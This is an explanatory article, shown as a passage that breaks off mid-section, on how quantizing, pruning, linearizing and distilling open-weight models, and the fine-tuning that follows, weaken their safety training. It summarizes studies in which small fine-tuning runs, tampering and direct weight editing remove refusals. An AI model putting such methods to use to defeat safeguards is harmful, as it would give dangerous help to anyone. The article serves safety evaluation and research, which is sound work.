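# Converting open-weight AI models and the loss of safety training

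## Released weights, safety training and the kinds of conversion

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually give such a model safety training before release so that it refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Many people who download the model then convert it by storing its parameters in a shorter number format so that it fits on a laptop, deleting some of its layers, or rebuilding it with parts that need less computation. Conversion covers any change to a released model's number format, size, structure or architecture that is meant to keep the model's abilities.

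People who convert a model normally check those abilities and little else. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that phones and laptops usually run a copy of a chat model that stores each weight in only 4 bits, rather than the version the developer evaluated. Third parties often make these copies with a single command, and users assume that the copies still refuse the same requests.

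### What the weights contain

A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights are the numbers it uses to do this. They hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, puts them at the centre of debates about openness in AI.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, lets the computation for each token use information from the tokens before it. It scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those tokens according to the weights. The second, the feed-forward part, then processes each token separately. Because attention compares each token with all earlier ones,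 the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and several conversions are designed to reduce that work.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of general text. Safety training comes later, is far shorter, and adjusts the same weights a little further. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over harmful answers.

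Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Safety training therefore mainly changes how a model responds to harmful requests, and the knowledge behind a refused answer usually stays in the weights. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this. Two models tended to refuse certain items from a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge when these were posed as open questions, but in the multiple-choice format they did about as well on those items as on the others.

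A safeguard is any measure that aims to keep a model from giving harmful help, including safety training and the removal of dangerous knowledge. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can also filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Casper and colleagues contrast that case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which nobody could withdraw. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that users can trivially switch them off. That leaves the safeguards inside the weights, which a conversion changes. Losing those safeguards matters more as models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research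 Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

### The conversions

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, survey the ways in which engineers alter a model's architecture after pretraining. Together with quantization, the main ones are these:

| Conversion | What changes | Outputs straight after the change |
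|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The model's numbers take fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16 | Slightly different at 8 bits, more so at 4 and below |
| Pruning | Weights, neurons or whole layers disappear | Different, sometimes badly damaged |
| Linearization | Layers whose cost grows in proportion to text length replace attention layers | Unusable until further training |
| Mixture-of-experts | Several "expert" networks replace one feed-forward network, and a router picks a few for each token | The same, if the experts are exact copies and their shares add up to one |
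| Diffusion | Attention looks both ways along the text, and the model fills in tokens in several passes instead of strictly left to right | Different until further training |
| Distillation | A student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher | The student has to learn them |

A function-preserving conversion changes a model's parameters or structure but leaves every output the same. A simple example is reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections. Converting a model to a mixture of experts can also preserve its function. If an engineer makes eight exact copies of a feed-forward network, and the router blends the outputs of any two in shares that add up to one, the result equals the original network's output. That equivalence ends when someone trains the new model further, which is normally the reason for making one. A lossy conversion changes at least some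 outputs, and all the other conversions in the table are lossy.

Distillation appears in the table as a conversion of its own, but it is also the usual means of repairing other conversions. Raje and colleagues, for instance, replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in two models and then trained each altered model to imitate its original. The standard training loss compares the two models' next-token probabilities:

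$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|p_\theta)=\sum_y p_T(y)\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of texts, $x_{<t}$ is the part of a text before position $t$, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the next token, and $p_\theta$ is the student's, where $\theta$ denotes the student's weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student assigns too little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.1 to one that opens an answer, while the student assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence at that position is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about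 0.23, and training pushes the student back towards refusing.

That push exists only if the training texts contain such a request. For this stage, Raje and colleagues used educational web pages, code and mathematical text, a typical choice when the aim is to recover general ability. Few if any terms in the loss on such a corpus concern refusal. A linearized student may still refuse because it starts with most of its teacher's weights, but a student that starts from other weights has to acquire the behaviour from another source. Raje and colleagues also use a variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, with the two distributions swapped inside the divergence. Whether this variant teaches refusal also depends on the choice of prompts.

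Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself extend the most advanced capabilities, but it can spread them cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to transfer strong abilities, and adds that the method works even on closed models.

### Three questions

Most conversions that do visible damage end with healing, a short training run that restores the lost abilities. A finished product that refuses less than the original could have lost its refusals at either step, so it helps to ask separately:

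- Does the conversion itself weaken refusal?
- Does the healing afterwards weaken it?
- Does conversion defeat safeguards that their designers built to resist changes to the weights?

Testing a model after conversion but before healing can separate the effects of the two steps. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) did this with four small pruned models in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. Pruning alone lowered the models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. One of the models regained its old pattern of refusals when the healing data included safety examples, but refused only half of the unsafe prompts when the data did not.

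Researchers cannot always test a model between the steps. After the first stage of linearization, in which each new layer learns to copy the one it replaced, Raje and colleagues describe the output as coherent but inaccurate and unrelated text. Counting refusals in such text would not be meaningful. Researchers can instead give the unconverted original the same training, as a control, and measure how much refusal it loses. Without a control, they may blame the new architecture for a loss that the training caused, because even light training on harmless data can weaken refusal in an unconverted model.

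Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. It needs separate treatment because even a function-preserving conversion might affect it. Such a conversion changes no outputs, so it cannot weaken refusal, but it rearranges the numbers that a defence may depend on, and further training could then have a different effect. Casper and colleagues list pruning, quantization, distillation and model merging among the changes known to impair safety. They add that research on tamper resistance has mostly tested fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, and has not yet tested the resistant methods against an attacker who uses these other changes.

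Accidental loss of safety training also differs from deliberate removal. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Someone with that aim gains little from a conversion that happens to lose a few refusals because, as Kaya remarks, anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly. Accidental loss matters to companies that build products on compressed copies and to their customers, who believe they are using the model that the developer tested. Evidence that quantization lowers a model's refusal rate by a few points is relevant to these groups, but it reveals little about the worst case. For that case, the Singapore Consensus calls on developers to test how much harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

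### Measuring refusal

Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and classify the replies. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer. To measure over-refusal, researchers use a separate list of harmless requests that look harmful and calculate the share the model declines.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100 percent. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, ran eight small models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that a detector based on refusal phrases counted 4.7 points fewer refusals at 4 bits. Using human labels, they estimated that 2.6 of those points had become harmful answers, 1.0 had become replies that neither refused nor helped, and 1.1 were still refusals that the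 detector had missed.

A badly damaged model can have a low attack success rate simply because its answers are too incoherent to be harmful. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports the same effect from garbled prompts. When five open-weight models received harmful requests in encoded or heavily altered spelling, harmful compliance fell almost to zero while failures to understand rose sharply. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 replies that a judge had marked as not harmful, written in Chinese and Hindi by smaller models. Only 40 percent were genuine refusals, and about half either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Kaya's judge labels incoherent replies separately, which solves part of the problem.

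Over-refusal, the refusal of safe prompts, is another thing to check. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the running memory that a model keeps of earlier text. At 2 bits, one model went from refusing 2 percent of safe prompts to refusing 85 percent. It also complied with 55 percent of the unsafe prompts that it had previously refused. The model had lost the ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but anyone who looked only at the safe prompts would have concluded that it had become more cautious.

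The instruments also make errors. Abbas and colleagues' first phrase list caught a third of the refusals in a sample chosen partly for its difficulty. One family of models used curly apostrophes in its refusals, and the list had only straight ones. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, gives an example in which an automatic judge marked a refusal as harmful because the model had written it with digits in place of letters. Abbas and colleagues explain that an instrument that errs equally often before and after conversion can make a real change look smaller, but cannot create a false one or reverse the direction of a real one. But if the conversion alters how the model phrases its refusals, the error rate can change too, and the study may report an effect that does not exist.

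Even with perfect labels, a comparison of two rates leaves out a good deal. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and 85 after conversion:

| | Refuses after | Answers after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Answered before** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The net loss is 5 points, but 10 of the original 90 refusals turned into answers, a flip rate of 11 percent. Five changes in the other direction offset half of that loss. Xu and colleagues use this share of lost refusals as their main measure. The idea goes back to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which showed that compressed models could stay within 2 points of the original's accuracy while 5 percent or more of their answers changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons of models on ability tests and found that individual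 results changed about five times as much as the overall score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, some answers had changed. Abbas and colleagues' tests show a similar pattern for refusals. The 4-bit version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, refused 6.2 points less often than the original, but its response changed on 17.7 percent of the prompts. That works out at roughly 12 percent changing from refusal to answer and 6 percent from answer to refusal.

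A high flip rate does not prove harm either, so it needs to be compared with a baseline from a change that should not matter. Kaya found that 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to their originals, received a different label on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, although the overall refusal rate did not change. Many replies in that setting were close to the line between refusing and complying. Abbas and colleagues changed only the order in which an 8-bit model processed 520 prompts, and 35 labels changed.

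It also needs enough prompts. In the example above, if flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30 percent of the time. By Singh's planning formula, if 15 percent of labels change, a researcher would need about 370 prompts to have a good chance of showing that the two refusal rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, even if the true rates were identical.

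## How further training weakens refusal

Many conversions end with healing, so the yardstick for judging them is how much refusal an unconverted model loses through further training alone.

### The 2023 findings

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safety training of two leading chat models of the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, and counted the share graded 5, the most harmful. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that share from 0.3 to 50 percent in Llama-2 and from 1.8 to 88.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents.

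Training on harmless data also weakened refusal, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent in Llama-2. A similar collection, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Mixing 250 refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8 percent, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. The models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than others, so the measured loss depends on which topics a test covers.

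Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why further training weakens refusal, but did not test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might make it less likely to refuse.

More recent models are no more resistant to this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3 chat model to 75.4 percent. The rates for two other versions of Llama 3 rose from zero to 59.6 and 85.7 percent. Performance on science questions and news text, which the models had also acquired through training, fell much less.

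### Recognition without refusal

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. Cao, Lyu and colleagues looked inside the models to find out which was happening in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026).

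As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a hidden state $h$ into a score:

$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

Researchers choose a probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. Cao and colleagues fitted probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the hidden states still encode whether a request is harmful in the same form, whereas refitting the probe on each version would show only that the information was still there in some form.

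They read the hidden states at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request. The other came slightly later, at the end of the fixed tokens that hand the turn to the assistant, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each position they measured how far apart the two kinds of request scored, and how much of that separation survived fine-tuning:

$$d'=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

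Here $\bar{s}$ is a mean score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the requests as well as before.

The study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and 18 had all their weights trained. Each run used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, a set of coding instructions, mathematical word problems or medical exam questions. Cao and colleagues then tested each version on 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests that they had not used to fit the probes. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning, as it did in 84 of the 138 versions. In the table, the second and fourth columns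 of figures cover only those 84, and the third covers every version.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, original (%) | Answered after fine-tuning (%) | Retention at end of request | Retention just before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.01–1.03 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
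| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 1.03–1.13 | 0.33–0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 11.8–47.6 | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 13.2–35.8 | 0.97–1.01 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 1.00–1.04 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 |

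At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including a Ministral model that answered 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. The more a version's harmful answers had increased, the less separation it kept (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it answered had moved furthest.

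For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused a request for help robbing a bank. It still refused after training on mathematical problems, but answered after training on Alpaca. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the request's score just before the response stayed at 1.01 after the mathematical training but fell to 0.52 after Alpaca.

These results are evidence against forgetting, at least in the sense of losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But a probe shows only that information can be read from a hidden state, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal. Some of the drift is unrelated to safety. A control probe for request length also lost separation just before the answer, keeping 58 percent of it in versions with weakened refusal and 72 percent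 in the rest.

The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test material, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with different styles. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and versions with weakened refusal kept 84 percent of the separation at the end of the request and 46 percent just before the answer. The difference between the two positions therefore remains, but "fully intact" overstates how well the model recognizes harm. The result may not extend to conversions that replace layers, because those change the network that produces the hidden states.

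The behavioural results are at least as useful for judging healing runs. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven models that are not mixtures of experts, whereas training on the mathematical and medical questions mostly left it within a few points of the original. Healing often uses general web text, which belongs to neither group. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median rise in harmful answers was already 9 points after an eighth of the training and reached 22 points by the end, so even a short healing run may weaken refusal.

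Refusal also varied by chance. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A 5-point drop in refusal after healing one converted model once is therefore not enough to show that the conversion caused the drop.

### The first few tokens

Why should so little training undo a safeguard? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ whose first token is $h_1$, the probability of the whole answer is

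$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can push this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, the probability of starting the answer. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the answer once it has begun, can stay high. If it does, raising the first factor again makes the whole answer likely again.

The researchers compared versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with and without safety training. The versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less further on. The versions without safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers began each answer with a few words of refusal. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the words. The models could evidently continue a refusal before they had any safety training.

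A further experiment tested the link with fine-tuning directly. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, its attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens of its answers, the rate rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of probabilities because it changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. Gemma lost almost no safety when trained on the same summaries, even without the penalty, so the loss is not universal.

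*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to the fact that a model learns little from a token it already predicts with confidence. If the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the squared size of the derivative of its output probabilities with respect to its raw scores is below $2\epsilon$, so the training signal almost vanishes. After "I cannot", even a model without safety training expects the rest of a refusal, so most of the learning happens on the opening words. Measurements on two Llama models support a looser version of this argument. The predicted probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, well short of the near-certainty that the proof assumes.

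Other findings limit the hypothesis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which three models saw their safety examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, its measure of how strongly training suppressed the text rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallow safety training therefore results from common methods and can be avoided. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models recognise harm more clearly as a harmful answer goes on, although this recognition shows up mainly when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. That fits Cao and colleagues' finding that recognition can outlast refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

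If the hypothesis is broadly right, a conversion could turn a refusal into an answer by shifting a few probabilities at the start of the response. Tests of general ability would probably not detect this change.

### Fine-tuned models in circulation

Laboratory experiments use datasets that researchers choose. To see what people publish, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, surveyed Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In January 2026 they looked at models of 1 to 2 billion parameters released since September 2024 and identified the four with the most fine-tuned derivatives: Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They collected 2,688 derivatives and kept the 1,298 whose model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files, contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check what each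 card documented.

Of those 1,298 cards, 1,067 stated the task and only 147, or 11 percent, mentioned safety. Even that figure overstates how often publishers documented safety, because it also counts cards that announced the removal of refusals.

Han and Takahashi then chose derivatives of two of the models by hand and compared them with the official chat versions on 15 public tests. Higher scores are better in every row:

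| Average score (0–100) | Llama-3.2-1B, original | Its derivatives | Qwen3-1.7B, original | Its derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 46.4 | 26.3 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 |

The Llama group's average safety loss of 4.9 points overstates the effect of further training, because one of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's own base model from before chat and safety training, which scored 17.5 points below the chat version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and the loss on cyber misuse shrinks from 4.8 points to 0.6. Individual models varied far more than the averages. One Llama derivative, trained on a content-safety dataset, scored 14.2 points lower on safety, while a Qwen derivative built for calling software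 tools scored 18.5 points higher. The Qwen group as a whole mostly lost the ability to accept harmless requests.

These averages do not estimate the safety of published derivatives in general, because the sample favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Every model also received the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden part of the loss. The three automatic judges all agreed on only 22 percent of the answers, so differences of a few points mean little. The comparison does show that a derivative's safety can differ from its original's by more than 10 points in either direction, and a buyer will rarely learn this from the model card.

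### Cheaper routes to the same result

It is easy to make an open-weight model answer harmful requests. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. It scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they met a harmful request, and counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model reached at least 0.74, including five with defences against tampering. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

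The same tests measured accidental and deliberate loss on one scale. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Both figures come from a search for the most harmful outcome, so ordinary users who fine-tune on harmless data would typically see less than 0.35.

Weakening refusal through further training takes little computing power. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model and ran their measurements on it in about half an hour on a single data-centre processor. Han and Takahashi note that editing the weights directly can also remove refusal, without any training.

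Replacing a model's layers and then retraining it to restore its performance is laborious by comparison. Conversion matters as a deliberate way to remove safeguards only if it can do something that easier methods cannot, such as defeat a safeguard that withstands ordinary fine-tuning or recover knowledge that the developer removed.

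## Replacing attention with linear-time layers

Engineers linearize a transformer, replacing some or all of its attention layers with linear-time ones, so that it can process long texts with less computation. Any loss of refusal would therefore normally be accidental. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted a 72-billion-parameter chat model for less than $2,000, using under 0.005 percent as much text as the model's original training.

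### Why attention needs so much memory

For the token at each position $t$, an attention layer computes three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the key of every token so far and uses the results to average the values:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

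Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The exponentials and the division make up the softmax. The layer reuses all the earlier keys and values for each new token, so the model stores them in a key-value cache that grows with the text.

*Transformers are RNNs* (2020) introduced linear attention, which needs no such cache. In its simplest form, the layer drops the softmax and uses the comparison itself as the weight. Rearranging the sum then separates the query from everything that came before it:

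$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s=S_t^\top q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$$

The matrix $S_t$, called the state, summarises all the earlier keys and values, and its size never changes. Attention layers run several of these computations side by side, in units called heads. If a head uses vectors of 128 numbers, its cache takes 256 numbers per token, while its state takes 128 × 128 numbers in total:

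| Tokens of text | Numbers in one head's cache | Numbers in one head's state |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |
| 131,072 | 33,554,432 | 16,384 |

Many models let several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller, but it still grows with every token.

Simple addition makes a poor memory. Suppose that reading the state with a certain key returns 10, and the text now supplies the value 20 for the same key. After the addition, the state returns 30. The delta rule corrects the old entry instead. It treats each token as a small learning step that reduces the error $\tfrac12\|S^\top k_t-v_t\|^2$, with a step size $\beta_t$ that the layer computes from the token. The gated delta rule also multiplies the old content by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, so that it gradually fades:

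$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$$

If the key has length 1, reading the new state with it gives

$$S_t^\top k_t=\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}^\top k_t+\beta_tv_t$$

Without fading, a step size of 1 returns 20 and a step size of 0.5 returns 15. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a layer from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each row of the state its own fading factor.

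A state of fixed size still cannot hold everything in a long text. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested converted versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, on finding items hidden in long texts. A version with no attention layers found 64 percent of the items in texts of about 8,000 tokens but only 2 percent at 32,000. A version that kept a quarter of its attention layers found 94 percent at 32,000. Many recent conversions are therefore hybrids that keep some attention layers.

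Hybrids still save a good deal of memory and time on long texts. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 7 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B and replaced the others with KDA. This cut the cache by up to 75 percent, and at 128,000 tokens the model started its answer two to four times sooner. On short texts, KDA generated tokens about 30 percent more slowly than ordinary attention, so linearization mainly benefits people who work with long documents or conversations.

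### The stages of a conversion

Most methods go through similar stages, though some teams skip one or change the order. Refusal could change at any of them:

| Stage | What engineers do | How refusal could change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing layers | Keep the attention layers that matter most in ability tests | Layers that matter for refusal may disappear |
| Transferring weights | Copy the rest of the model and reuse attention weights where they fit | The copied weights carry over part of the safety training |
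| Matching hidden states | Train each new layer to reproduce the old layer's output | The match may be poor for requests unlike the training text |
| Distilling end to end | Train the whole model to imitate the original's next-token probabilities | Refusals may return if the texts include harmful requests |
| Instruction training | Train on requests with good answers | Refusals may return or weaken further, depending on the data |

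To choose which layers to keep, Chen and colleagues replaced one attention layer at a time and measured the model's recall $R_i$ and its common-sense reasoning $C_i$ without layer $i$. They then computed an importance score:

$$s_i=\frac{\max_j R_j-R_i}{\max_j C_j-C_i+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A layer scores high if replacing it damages recall a lot but common sense only a little. Kostelec and colleagues instead started from a fully linear model and restored the attention layers that most improved its predictions on three kinds of text. Neither method measures refusal, so neither specifically protects a layer that matters mainly for refusal.

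The new layers also compute queries, keys and values, so they can start from the old attention weights. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) replaced half the attention layers of the chat model Zephyr-7B with Mamba layers, another linear-time design. The result scored 6.69 out of 10 on a test of chat quality when the new layers started from the attention weights, and 1.04 when they started from random numbers. Copying all the weights is not always necessary, since Kostelec and colleagues got good results with random starting weights for the queries and keys. In all these conversions the feed-forward parts start as exact copies, and they may well contain some of the safety training.

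The next stage trains each new layer to match the output of the attention layer it replaces. The loss is $\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2$, summed over the training text, where $h_t$ is the old layer's output and $\hat h_t$ is the new layer's. During this stage, each new layer receives its inputs from the original model, so errors from earlier new layers do not affect it. These errors begin to accumulate when the new layers run together. End-to-end distillation, with the KL loss described earlier, is meant to correct this.

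Teams differ most in how they finish training the converted model. Goldstein and colleagues used web text at every stage, ending with longer passages. Chen and colleagues did the same and warned that alignment behaviours from the original's chat training "may be diminished" as a result, but they did not measure this. They overstated the problem by calling it a shortcoming of all existing methods for making hybrids, because Wang and colleagues had built their method around repeating the chat training. Wang's converted model learned first from answers written by the original chat model, then from public instruction data, and finally from pairs of better and worse answers.

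The final training can strongly affect how a converted model behaves. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into four specialists for mathematics, science, code and chat, then averaged their weights. On a test of following precise instructions, the chat specialist reached 37 percent of the original model's score, while the averaged model reached 87 percent. Both had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training data and the averaging.

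Wang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, show a similar effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42.7. A version with half its attention layers replaced scored 40.0 after distillation from a larger Llama model, and 46.1 after preference training. TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusal, but these figures suggest that conversion can weaken a behaviour at one stage and strengthen it beyond its original level at another. Testing refusal only in the finished model would miss such changes.

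### The conversion that got stuck on "A"

*Stuck on "A"* (Bao, 2026) examined what one conversion damaged. Bao took the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B-Base, kept every fourth attention layer and replaced the other 21 with KDA. The whole project ran on one rented GPU and used tens of millions of tokens, whereas other teams had used hundreds of millions or billions.

Bao tracked cross-entropy and C-Eval scores. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. C-Eval is a Chinese multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

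Matching the hidden states reduced the cross-entropy from 9.48 to 4.13, but the C-Eval score was 25.5 percent, barely better than guessing. After 7,000 steps of end-to-end distillation, the student's cross-entropy was within 0.128 nats of the original's, so the probability it gave the correct next token was, on geometric average, about 88 percent of what the original gave. But its C-Eval score was only 28.8 percent, against about 50.6 for the original.

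The student might have lost the knowledge, or only the ability to express it as a letter. To test this, Bao wrote 161 new multiple-choice questions from the training texts and asked each one four times, moving the options along one place each time so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter from A to D. A model that chooses by content should change its letter as the correct answer moves, while a model that always answers "A" is right exactly one time in four.

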